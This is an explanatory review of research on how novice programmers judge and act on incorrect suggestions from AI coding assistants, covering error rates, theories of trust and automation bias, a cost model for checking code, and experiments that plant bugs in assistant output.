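# How novice programmers decide whether to trust incorrect answers from AI coding assistants, and what it costs them

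## Wrong answers from coding assistants and the choice a beginner faces

An AI coding assistant writes, completes, explains or repairs code. It runs on a language model, software trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Novice programmers, meaning people in a first or second programming course or at a similar level, commonly use these assistants. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) reports that 87.8% of students who answered a survey in a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia had used an assistant for the course at least once. Most of the suggestions an assistant offers on beginner material, whether code, fixes or explanations, are right. Some are wrong, and the learner has to decide what to do with each suggestion without knowing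 whether it is correct.

In an exercise from an introductory C course at the University of Auckland, a student needs a function that counts the negative values in an array, which is a numbered list of values. The assistant's code checks whether each value is below zero, but then runs `count += 2` instead of `count++`, so it adds two for each negative value instead of one. The code compiles and returns a plausible whole number, but for an array with three negative values it returns 6. For an array with none it correctly returns 0, so a student who tests only that case won't notice the error. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, inserted this error deliberately, but for one student in three, the assistant's first reply to the same exercise was wrong without their intervention.

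### Forms of help and kinds of wrong answer

Beginners use these tools in two main ways. The first is a chat window, where the learner types or pastes a question and copies back whatever looks useful. Learners use chat for much more than writing code from scratch. Among the 32 beginners in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), 22 already used language models to debug code and 20 to explain it, but only 10 to generate it.

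Tools such as GitHub Copilot propose code in the file where the learner is working. Giacaman, Terragni and colleagues (2026), in *Commenting with Copilot*, explain that a programmer can either start typing code for Copilot to continue or write a comment in plain language for Copilot to turn into code. They followed 1,161 second-year students through four yearly runs (2023 to 2026) of an activity in which students could prompt Copilot only with comments. In the end, 99.3% of submissions passed every test, after an average of about three attempts each. Those students had an automatic test suite that listed which behaviours still failed, a check that a beginner working alone in an editor has to supply.

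Some wrong answers are much easier to notice than others. Code that crashes or does not compile produces an error message. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), an analysis of 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models, separates these failures from programs that run to the end but return the wrong output. Lepp and Kaimre found two of the visible failures when they gave the Tartu course's tests to five assistants. A Copilot program had a misplaced quotation mark, and a Claude program was missing one import line. Both scored zero under the course's rules, though each needed only a tiny repair. A beginner might struggle to fix either program but would be unlikely to miss that something was wrong.

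The double count doesn't trigger an error message. To catch it, the learner has to run the code on an input that exposes the fault and compare the output with an answer worked out another way.

A correct program for the wrong task is even harder to spot. Another Auckland exercise asked students to sort part of an array. One student thought the examples showed a reversal, asked for one and got working code. The code would have passed a check based on that reading of the task, and only the course's hidden tests showed that it was wrong.

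A wrong explanation does not come with code the learner can run. On the Tartu exam, all five assistants wrongly answered that a Java interface (a list of methods that an implementing class must provide) cannot contain constants. ChatGPT and Copilot also wrongly said that a `catch` block catches errors thrown inside the `catch` block before it. A student could test either claim with a few lines of Java, but would first need a reason to doubt it.

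### How often assistants err on beginner tasks

Coding assistants now seldom fail outright on self-contained exercises. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) report in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* that, in recent evaluations, models solve nearly all standard exercises from the first two university programming courses. Assistants also seem to handle specialised material well, judging by *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026), which covers a course on programming quantum computers.

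The Tartu results show the kinds of errors that assistants still make. ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Microsoft 365 Copilot each wrote six programs from the unaltered Estonian test papers, with one attempt at each and no follow-up. Of the 30 programs, 18 earned full marks, 10 lost at most one point out of 16, and the two that did not compile earned nothing. The small deductions were for details such as making a method public when the task required a private one. On the final exam, which has shorter questions about concepts, the assistants averaged between 29.5 and 31 points out of 33, compared with a student average of 26.9. Many of the points the assistants lost were on interfaces, abstract classes and questions about pictures. A year earlier ChatGPT had averaged 23.8 on the same questions, so these figures will soon be out of date.

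Coding assistants score lower when answering confused students' questions than when solving set exercises. Van Mullem and colleagues took 170 real questions from a beginners' Python course, had an expert write a reference answer to each, and used a language model to score other answers from 0 to 5 by how many of the expert's teaching points they covered. About 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers scored 4 or more. The course's own teachers, working under time pressure, scored that high on 41% of the questions they had answered. The other 48% of Gemini's answers were not necessarily wrong, because an incomplete answer can also score low. But a learner will quite often get only part of what an expert would have told them.

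Errors were far more common between 2022 and 2024, and many of the experiments on novices used assistants from those years. In *Conversing with Copilot* (2022), Copilot solved about half of 166 beginner problems at the first attempt and 60% of the rest after the problems were reworded, or about 80% altogether. *A systematic review of research on large language models* (Zhu, Xu and Ericson, 2025) reports that Codex, the model then behind Copilot, solved around 80% of past introductory exam problems.

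Help with debugging was worse. *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 150 real requests. The replies identified at least one real fault in 123 cases and every real fault in 82, but 72 replies included nonexistent faults. Acting on a false report can break working code. *AI-enhanced Auto-correction of Programming Exercises* (2023) describes a correct loop that printed the odd numbers up to 10 by running while `i < 6`. GPT-3.5 suggested changing the condition to `i <= 10`, which would have printed the odd numbers up to 19.

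Newer models found more of the real faults but were no more selective. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo identified a relevant fault in 68% to 96% of its comments on failing programs, depending on the exercise, compared with 37% to 77% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Over 45% of GPT-4 Turbo's comments also raised issues unrelated to the failure.

By spring 2024, a chat assistant with access to course materials was already answering questions fairly well. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) checked 600 answers from a GPT-4 system in three computing courses, one of them introductory. They judged 92.33% correct and helpful, 2.17% erroneous, and 5.5% unhelpful or irrelevant. They did the grading themselves, and several of them work for the company behind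 the system. Models did worse on less common kinds of programming. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), GPT-4o fully solved 69.8% of the homework and the average model 52.6%, though newer models have since replaced those tested.

### Where the remaining errors sit

The Tartu researchers pasted in complete task descriptions, while the Auckland students had to write their own from a picture of inputs and outputs that the assistant never received. In the 2025 course, the first reply contained wrong code that the assistant had produced itself for 33% of students on the counting exercise, 68% on sorting part of an array and 93% on adding binary numbers. The model, GPT-4o-mini, was small, which must explain some of the gap between the two universities. The difference in task descriptions probably explains much of the rest.

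*Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined what was missing from 1,286 first requests that had led to wrong code in the 2024 run of the same course. Among the 162 failures on counting negatives, 94% did not specify what type of value the function should return, 79% did not properly describe its inputs and 64% did not properly describe its output. One student asked for a program that "outputs amount of negative numbers in the array", which could mean a function that prints the number or one that returns it. The researchers analysed only failed requests, so the percentages do not show that each omission caused a failure. Successful requests may well have left out some of the same details, and several students remarked that the assistant filled gaps for them, though its guesses may not match the exercise.

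More capable models can still have this problem. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examined benchmark tasks that models kept failing and traced many of the failures to ambiguous instructions paired with strict tests. Sometimes a weaker model passed because its code followed the instructions literally, while stronger models' code relied on assumptions that were generally sensible but wrong for that test.

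Large projects are another source of trouble. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports an online discussion of assessment held in July 2026 among about 70 computing teachers. One participant said that AI-resistant programming assignments are no longer possible, while the moderator thought they were possible but would last perhaps a semester. Yet one teacher had found that models performed poorly on two connected concerns at once, and had designed a semester-long project around that weakness. Another, who ran a 700-student systems course, inspected the code from an open-ended final project and saw immediately that it did not meet the specification. She doubted that her teaching assistants would have noticed without a lot of training. These are teachers' impressions, not measurements, but if teaching assistants might miss such faults, a first-year student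 is unlikely to catch them.

A long answer can look complete when it is not. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) tested an extreme case by giving cheaper models 992 problems in bulk. Some runs skipped whole blocks, such as problems 541 to 560, without any notice. Every method that appeared had the required name and format, and almost none was marked as unfinished, but 38.4% of them made no real attempt at the problem. A beginner who asks for a whole project in a single message runs a milder version of the same risk.

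Chance also affects whether an answer is correct. A language model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs, as *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) notes. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research in which models sometimes produce correct code and sometimes incorrect code for the same task, more so when the task is complex. Overall accuracy can hold steady even when individual results vary. When *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 items (not beginner tasks), the success rate stayed near 96% each time, but the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the items. Two classmates can therefore enter the same exercise and get different answers, one right and one wrong.

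### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the degree to which a learner expects the assistant to be right, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Acceptance, which some papers call compliance, is the behaviour of acting on a suggestion. A student with a deadline in ten minutes may accept code that they half expect to fail. Learners may also avoid an assistant for reasons other than distrust of its answers. Of the eight beginners in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* who did not use language models for code, only one gave doubts about correctness as the reason. Four were worried about depending on AI too much, and two about plagiarism.

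How often a learner accepts suggestions tells us little until we know which suggestions were right. Over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions that the learner accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right suggestions that the learner rejects. The teachers at the July workshop were concerned about both. Suppose two learners each receive 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

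| | 80 right suggestions | 20 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Sound acceptance: first learner 76, second learner 80 | Over-reliance: first learner 12, second learner 8 |
| **Rejected** | Under-reliance: first learner 4, second learner 0 | Sound rejection: first learner 8, second learner 12 |

Both learners accept 88 of 100 suggestions, an acceptance rate of 88%. The first accepts 12 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance of 60%, and rejects 4 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance of 5%. The second accepts 8 of the wrong ones and all of the right ones, an over-reliance of 40% and an under-reliance of zero. The two learners look the same in a log that records only how often people click "accept". To distinguish them, a researcher has to know which suggestions were wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant the errors.

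The over-reliance rate also does not measure how often the assistant is wrong. If the assistant improved until only 5 suggestions in 100 were wrong, and the first learner still accepted 60% of those, the rate would stay the same but accepted errors would fall from 12 to 3.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the assistant is right on the kind of task at hand. Both learners in the example could have perfectly calibrated trust, believing that 80 suggestions in 100 are right, and still not know which 20 are wrong. They need verification to identify those. Verification is anything a learner does to find out whether a suggestion is right, such as reading it, running it, testing it, tracing it by hand or asking someone else.

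A coding assistant's accuracy can vary widely from one task to another. In the 2025 Auckland course, before the researchers altered anything, the assistant's first reply was correct for 64% of the students who tried to count negatives and for fewer than 4% of those who tried binary addition. Both exercises were part of the same week-long assignment and used the same assistant. A student who judged the assistant by the counting exercise would have trusted it far too much on binary addition.

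## Theories of how trust forms and when checking pays

### The cycle of trust, acceptance and performance

Much of the theory about trust in AI assistants comes from earlier research on pilots, drivers and factory operators who worked with automatic controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, combined that research into a cycle in which people's trust in a system influences how much they rely on it, their reliance affects how well the task goes, and the result they see changes their trust for next time. Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026), in *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers*, apply the cycle to beginners using GitHub Copilot. Trust leads a learner to accept suggestions, the accepted code helps or hurts the program, and the outcome raises or lowers trust before the next task.

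The last step depends on the learner noticing the outcome. A student who tests the Auckland double count only on an array without negatives sees a correct result, and so has reason to trust the assistant more even though its answer was wrong.

Both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves. People monitor a system less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even if the system sometimes fails. Someone who distrusts a system and stops using it sees little evidence that it has improved. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to give the task to the system and another to do everything manually.

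A fault lowers trust most when it happens and has smaller effects afterwards, and trust takes time to recover. Bad experiences tend to affect trust more than good ones, and in factory simulations a small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one. If the same holds for coding assistants, a beginner might lose less trust in an assistant that always omits the same import line than in one that occasionally returns a wrong total.

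Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how much a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions instead of applying equally to the whole system. The Auckland students needed to make such distinctions because the assistant's accuracy varied so much between exercises.

Even when learners' trust in an assistant matches its reliability, time pressure, workload, perceived risk and effort also affect what they do. Gardella and colleagues found no clear link between beginners' trust before a session and the number of suggestions they then accepted. They point out that accepting a suggestion had little downside for participants, who could run ready-made tests and undo the change. Under those conditions, someone who doubts a suggestion may still try it.

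### How a beginner judges generated code

A learner cannot directly observe how accurate an assistant is. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) presents a model called MATCH to explain how people still form a judgement. In this model, a system has three qualities that users cannot see: its ability, the intentions behind its design, and whether its way of working suits the user's goal. Users judge these qualities from cues in the system's output, in information about how it works, and in the ways they can interact with it.

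*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to Copilot, although its participants were advanced students. Ability is how well Copilot understands and writes code. Intention is how well Copilot's purpose fits the programmer's, and process is how the underlying language model works. The cues include the code, the list of files Copilot used as context, and features such as the chat window.

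Four cues stand out to a beginner reading the double-counting function. The code is fluent, with sensible names and familiar constructions; it is tidily formatted; it runs; and it may come with a confident explanation that the loop "counts each negative value". A correct version would show the same four cues, so none of them helps the student tell `count += 2` from `count++`.

Fluency and formatting are almost no help in judging whether an answer is correct, because language models produce neat text for wrong programs too. Whether the code runs is a better cue, but code that runs may still return a wrong result or solve the wrong task.

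The final step in MATCH is the user's judgement, which can rest on careful evaluation or a rule of thumb. Careful evaluation is what the student does when they trace the loop on an array with three negative values, expect 3 and get 6. A rule of thumb might be "professional-looking code is probably right". Liao and Sundar describe several that people apply to AI. Some people assume that machines are more reliable than humans. Others treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without considering its content.

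Another common rule of thumb is to trust an AI more when it agrees with one's own view. This may work well enough for an expert, but Liao and Sundar warn that it can mislead a novice. The Auckland student, for example, mistook a sorting exercise for a reversal exercise, and the assistant's code matched the misreading.

People rely on rules of thumb when they lack the motivation or the ability to evaluate carefully, and a beginner close to a deadline may lack both. People also give extra weight to first impressions. Courses usually start with easy exercises, on which assistants are most accurate, so a learner's first impression may be a poor guide to an assistant's accuracy on later tasks.

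Relying on rules of thumb can be reasonable, since nobody can examine everything. One such rule is to run the code on a case worked out by hand, which would give a beginner a good chance of catching the double count.

### Automation bias and low self-confidence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a student accepts an incorrect `count += 2`. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a student never tries an empty array because the assistant never mentioned one.

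*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study does not show how the readers would have done without any suggestions. The review considers it plausible that fluent, assured language strengthens the bias toward accepting AI suggestions, but found no study that had tested this directly.

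Divided attention seems to be one reason beginners trust incorrect answers. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A beginner may be trying to understand the exercise, remember the syntax and finish on time all at once.

Low self-confidence can lead novices to accept an assistant's answer even if their trust in the assistant hasn't risen. Suppose two classmates each expect the assistant to be right 70% of the time. One expects to solve the exercise alone 90% of the time and writes the code by hand. The other expects to solve it alone only 40% of the time and accepts the assistant's suggestion. If a bad test result then lowers the second student's estimate to 20%, that student has even more reason to rely on the assistant. A trust questionnaire would show no difference between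 the classmates and no change after the test.

Lee and See report that operators of automatic controls tended to favour manual control when they trusted themselves more than the system, and the automation when they did not. Programmers may make a similar comparison. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from researchers who write code. The less experienced programmers rated the tool's ability above their own, and the experienced ones did the reverse. However, less experienced people are not always less confident. In one comparison that Lee and See cite, students had more confidence in themselves than pilots did and handed fewer tasks to the automation.

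### A rule for when checking pays

So far the theories explain why a learner might accept a suggestion unchecked. They don't settle whether doing so is a mistake, because checking takes time and can itself go wrong. A simple rule compares the average cost of accepting a suggestion unchecked with the average cost of checking it first. It needs seven quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong.
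- *q* is the chance that a check finds the fault, if there is one.
- *L* is the cost of a missed fault.
- *r* is the cost of repairing a fault once the learner has found it.
- *c* is the cost of the check.
- *f* is the chance that the check leads the learner to reject a right answer.
- *F* is the cost of that mistaken rejection.

A learner who never checks pays *L* whenever the suggestion is wrong, an average of *p·L*. A learner who checks always pays *c*. If the suggestion is wrong, the check finds the fault with probability *q*, and the learner pays *r* for the repair. Otherwise the fault slips through and costs *L*. If the suggestion is right, there is still a chance *f* of paying *F*. The average cost of checking is therefore:

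*c + p·q·r + p·(1 − q)·L + (1 − p)·f·F*

Checking pays when this total is less than *p·L*, which simplifies to:

*p·q·(L − r) > c + (1 − p)·f·F*

Suppose that one suggestion in five is wrong and a check finds half the faults. A missed fault takes up 40 minutes and repairing a caught one takes 10, so each catch saves 30 minutes. Checking therefore saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 30, or 3 minutes, per suggestion. The learner also rejects one right answer in ten and loses 10 minutes each time, an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.8 minutes, per suggestion. The net saving is 2.2 minutes, so a check is worth making only if it takes no longer than that.

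These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Changing only *p* and *q* gives the following limits:

| Chance the suggestion is wrong | Check finds 90% of faults | Check finds 50% | Check finds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 13.0 minutes | 7.0 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| **20%** | 4.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| **5%** | 0.4 minutes | Not worth checking | Not worth checking |

Checking looks less worthwhile when errors are rarer or the learner is less skilled. For a learner who finds half the faults, it stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 6% of suggestions are wrong. A learner who struggles to read code may also reject more correct answers. If that rejection rate, *f*, rose from 0.1 to 0.3 in the original example, the limit on worthwhile checking time would fall from 2.2 minutes to 0.6.

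How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the task. With the other numbers unchanged, the Auckland error rates would justify almost 5 minutes of checking on the counting exercise, where 36% of first replies were not correct, and more than 14 minutes on binary addition, where over 96% were not correct.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a check should last if finding a fault is like searching for a lost object, with the chance of success levelling off over time. The model leaves out the possibility of rejecting a correct suggestion by mistake. Under these assumptions, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds the average time needed to find a fault divided by the time saved by finding it. Catching a fault saves 30 minutes in the example above, so a learner who needs 5 minutes on average to find one should check when more than one suggestion in six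 is wrong. For a learner who needs 15 minutes, the threshold is one in two.

Lijo also shows why excessive trust can feel efficient. The time saved is visible immediately, while the time lost to missed defects comes later and may be someone else's. In one example, each missed defect loses ten hours. A worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of checking and repair per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed defects are included. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes.

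Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled workers who choose between doing a task by hand, delegating it and checking the result, or delegating it without checking. In their model, two workers with nearly equal checking ability can rationally choose opposite strategies. An employer may then get worse work even though each worker has chosen well by their own standards. Something similar could happen in a course, where a student may want to finish an exercise while the teacher wants the student to understand it.

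The best direct evidence for this kind of reasoning comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five experiments, 731 online participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, the same rate as in the worked example. When participants saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed route made no difference to over-reliance on those mazes but reduced it on the largest, which took the most effort to solve unaided. Explanations that were easier to check also reduced over-reliance, as did higher pay for correct answers.

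A route highlighted on a maze is easy to check because a wrong one visibly crosses a wall. Some participants instead received written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to check because the reader has to match each step to the maze. A paragraph explaining a program is more like the written directions. A failing test is probably the closest programming equivalent to seeing the route cross a wall.

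### What the rule leaves out

Learners do not do this arithmetic before accepting a suggestion. Lee and See argue that accounts of trust based on calculated costs and benefits overstate people's mental capacities and understate the role of feeling, and that even experts rarely compare options exhaustively. This is a serious objection to the rule as a description of how people think, but a weaker objection to using it to predict what they do. The maze participants responded to effort and reward in roughly the expected way, and Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that much of the weighing is subconscious.

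Learners may not know *p* or *q*, and this problem is harder to solve. The maze participants first practised with feedback on every answer, which gave them some idea of how often the AI was wrong. Beginners rarely get such complete feedback. People also misjudge imperfect automation. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, they often underestimate its reliability, perhaps because they expected it to be flawless.

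Learners can find the error rate only by doing checks that may not be worthwhile under the rule. By Lijo's method, a learner would need 47 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the roughly 6% at which checking stopped being worthwhile in the example. Each answer would need a reliable check, which a beginner who misses half the faults can't provide.

Judging one's own checking skill is also hard. O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers' confidence in their evaluation of an AI's output had no reliable association with the checks they reported making. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves. If beginners are similar, they could feel sure they had checked an answer properly without having done much.

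The rule also omits what learners gain from checking. It counts the few minutes spent tracing a correct program as wasted, but the learner may get better at reading loops. If practice raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 in the worked example, checking would save an average of 2.4 more minutes on each later suggestion, or two hours over 50 suggestions. Beginners who check only when they expect it to save time immediately may never become skilled enough for checking to save them time.

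### Predictions that studies can test

A single accepted error fits every one of these theories. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

If the trust cycle is right, learners who report more trust before a session should accept more suggestions during it. Their trust should fall after errors they notice, but stay the same or rise after errors they miss. Testing this requires repeated questionnaires and a record of which suggestions were wrong.

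MATCH implies that presentation affects trust even when the code stays the same. Adding a confident explanation to a faulty function should raise trust in it, especially among learners who lack the skill or motivation to examine it. If automation bias occurs, learners who receive a wrong suggestion should make mistakes, even when they have the information needed to catch the error, that learners who receive no suggestion avoid.

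Among learners who trust the assistant equally, self-confidence should still affect how readily they accept its answers. Under the checking rule, learners should over-rely less when checks take less effort, when they are better at checking, or when the stakes are higher, even if their trust doesn't change. A more accurate assistant should increase over-reliance, because learners who know that errors have become rare should check less and accept a larger share of the wrong answers that remain.

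## Experiments on noticing and repairing wrong answers

### Why researchers plant errors

To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong. They can let students work normally and identify the assistant's mistakes afterwards, but this produces very few cases when the assistant is usually right. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) sorted 315 conversations that students had with ChatGPT while answering quiz questions. In 13 of them, the student followed an incorrect answer and got the question wrong, and in another 9, the student disregarded an incorrect answer and got the question right. The researchers concluded that the students did not over-rely on ChatGPT. Yet students followed the incorrect answer in 59% of those 22 conversations, although that is too few cases to put much weight on the figure.

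Assistants make more natural mistakes on hard exercises and vague requests, so the students who receive wrong answers tend to have harder work or less precise prompts than their classmates. If those students accept many errors, it is difficult to say whether the cause is the student, the exercise or the kind of error.

Planting errors avoids both problems, because the researchers decide how many wrong suggestions each learner sees and can give everyone the same ones. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this design in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*. They gave 50 undergraduates in computing-related courses, all with some Python experience, 14 programming problems in random order. Each problem came with a chatbot recommendation that the researchers had written in advance. Eight recommendations were sound, and six contained a fault such as a wrong loop condition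 or a missing parenthesis. The researchers could then calculate each student's over-reliance from the six faulty recommendations and under-reliance from the eight sound ones.

Students who rated their programming knowledge higher rejected fewer sound recommendations (a correlation of −0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1). But nothing the researchers measured beforehand, including general trust in AI, predicted how much faulty advice a student followed. Students who followed more faulty advice trusted the chatbot more afterwards (0.44) and were more satisfied with it (0.35).

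Pitts and colleagues suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted error strengthens trust and makes the next error easier to accept. Their results fit part of this loop, since a student who misses an error has no reason to trust the assistant less. The results give less support to the idea that trust caused students to accept errors, because trust before the task predicted nothing. Trust in this chatbot could have grown during the session and then affected later choices, but a questionnaire at the end can't show whether the trust or the accepted errors came first.

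The main drawback of planting errors is that it makes the experiment less realistic. Six of the 14 recommendations were faulty, an error rate of 43%, which is far higher than a current assistant's rate when given complete descriptions of beginner exercises. If learners check more when they notice frequent errors, as the checking rule predicts, experiments like this one may underestimate how readily they accept the rare errors of a better assistant.

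### Wrong lines in a code editor

In an editor, suggestions appear without the student asking for them. An eye-tracking study of Copilot users found that these suggestions often misled less prepared students, but such studies are hard to run with large groups. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) therefore built Clover, an editor extension that works much like Copilot and records what students do with each suggestion. When a student pauses while typing, Clover uses Google's Gemini 3 model to suggest a single line of code, which the student can insert by pressing Tab.

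Clover occasionally proposed a line designed to conflict with what the student was trying to do, such as `count--` (subtract one) where the program needed `count++` (add one). The researchers call these lines attention checks. Students failed a check if they accepted the line and left it unchanged, and passed if they ignored it or changed or deleted it immediately after accepting it.

The 55 students in the analysis were taking a first-year Java course at Temple University in Philadelphia, the second in the introductory sequence. Their instructor normally prohibited generative AI but made an exception for this lab. After a 15-minute warm-up, they had an hour for the rainfall problem, a standard exercise in research on programming education. Students usually have to compute the average of a series of rainfall readings, ignoring invalid values and stopping at a marker that ends the data. Nobody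 told the students that some suggestions would be wrong on purpose, because knowing would have changed how they behaved. The university's ethics board approved the deception.

On average, each student ignored 36.3 suggestions, accepted 18.4 unchanged, and accepted another 17.7 but edited them straight away. Students varied widely. Ten never used Tab to accept a line and leave it unchanged, while others accepted so many lines that the standard deviation for accepted suggestions (30.9) was well above the mean. Students' average time between seeing a suggestion appear and taking their next action ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds.

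Hutchison and colleagues then compared these habits with failed checks and with the number of tests each finished program passed. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares the students' rankings on two measures. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

| Measures compared | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| Share of suggestions accepted with Tab, and share of checks failed | 0.73 |
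| Average looking time, and share of checks failed | −0.26 |
| Share of checks failed, and tests passed | −0.17 |
| Average looking time, and tests passed | −0.17 |
| Share of suggestions accepted with Tab, and tests passed | −0.10 |
| Number of times the student ran the code, and tests passed | 0.26 |

Only the 0.73 correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because with 55 students a correlation has to be about 0.27 or stronger, in either direction.

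That figure does not show that students who press Tab a lot have worse judgement than their classmates. If nobody in a class read the suggestions, a student who accepted 80% of them at random would fail about 80% of the checks, and one who accepted 20% would fail about 20%. The correlation across the class would be close to 1 even though the students did not differ in judgement. Failed checks that a student accepted with Tab also count towards that student's Tab rate, which builds some of the correlation into the measures.

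A better test of judgement would compare each student's acceptance rate for planted lines with the same student's rate for ordinary ones. A student who accepts 80% of ordinary lines and 20% of planted lines is telling them apart quite well, while one who accepts 80% of both is not. Clover's logs record both kinds of suggestion, so researchers could make this comparison with data like these.

Students who looked at suggestions for longer failed slightly fewer checks. The link between looking time and task performance is less clear because the paper's results and discussion conflict. The results give a correlation of −0.17, meaning that students who looked longer passed slightly fewer tests, but the discussion links longer looking to slightly better performance. The correlation is the better guide, though it is too weak to rule out chance. Looking time is also hard to interpret because a long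 pause can mean careful reading or confusion, and, as the researchers point out, an experienced student may recognise and reject a bad line almost at once.

Students who accepted more wrong lines did hardly any worse on the rainfall task, probably partly because of how it was scored. Of the 55 students, 22 passed all 26 tests, and the class average was 10.4 tests, exactly what 22 perfect scores and 33 zeros would give. The score was therefore close to pass or fail, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

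Students who accepted a wrong line could also repair it later, after running their code and seeing which tests failed. On average they ran it 15.5 times. Those who ran it more often tended to spend less time looking at suggestions (ρ = −0.47) and to fail more checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted suggestions quickly and used the tests to check them afterwards, which can be sensible when a test run takes a few seconds. A failed check shows that a student accepted an error, but the error may not have remained in the final program.

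### Repairing planted bugs in Auckland

The 2025 Auckland assignment focused far more on what students do after an error becomes apparent. Of the 1,037 students enrolled in the introductory C course, 917 attempted at least one of its five exercises, and they could earn full credit by solving two. Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one exercise. Students solved the exercise in 89.57% of these sessions.

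The platform handled every request for code in the same way:

1. The student described the function in plain language, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it.
2. The platform ran the code against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged. The researchers call this a natural bug.
3. If the code passed, the same model received new instructions to act as an expert in injecting bugs, and it wrote five faulty versions.
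4. The platform tested these versions and gave the student the first one that compiled but failed a test. This was an injected bug.
5. If none of the five qualified, the student received the correct code. This happened in about 7% of cases.

Most of the injected bugs were small. One reversed the comparison in a sorting function, so the values came out in the wrong order. Another returned the position after the last zero instead of the zero's own position, and a third started a binary addition with a carry of 1 instead of 0. The platform injected bugs into almost every correct reply, so students could seldom finish without editing the code themselves.

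At the start of the activity, the students were explicitly warned that the model was likely to make mistakes and told to read its code carefully and edit it by hand where necessary. The interface did not show whether a bug was natural or injected.

The clearest comparison uses only sessions in which the first reply contained a bug:

| | Injected bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 67.57% | 45.42% |
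| Student sent a new prompt first | 31.46% | 51.71% |
| Immediate success | 89.92% | 51.16% |
| Median edit distance | 4 characters | 24 characters |
| Mean edit-and-run attempts | 1.51 | 2.15 |

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Turning `count += 2` back into `count++` takes four edits, the median for injected bugs. The means are higher, at 22 characters for injected bugs and 94 for natural ones, because some students rewrote large parts of the program.

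Students who edited the code had "immediate success" if it passed the tests before they sent another prompt. For students who sent a new prompt, it meant that the assistant's next reply was correct before the platform inserted any bug. After an injected bug, the previous prompt had already produced correct code, so a similar one would probably do so again. The 87.74% success rate for these new prompts is therefore weak evidence of skill at repair. The rates for students who edited first are more informative, at 92.22% for injected bugs and 63.33% for natural ones.

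So first-year students were very good at fixing a small fault when they knew it was there, often on the first attempt. But they knew because the platform showed them a failed test along with the code. The experiment measured only repair, so we don't know how many students would have noticed the double count if the code had simply appeared in an editor.

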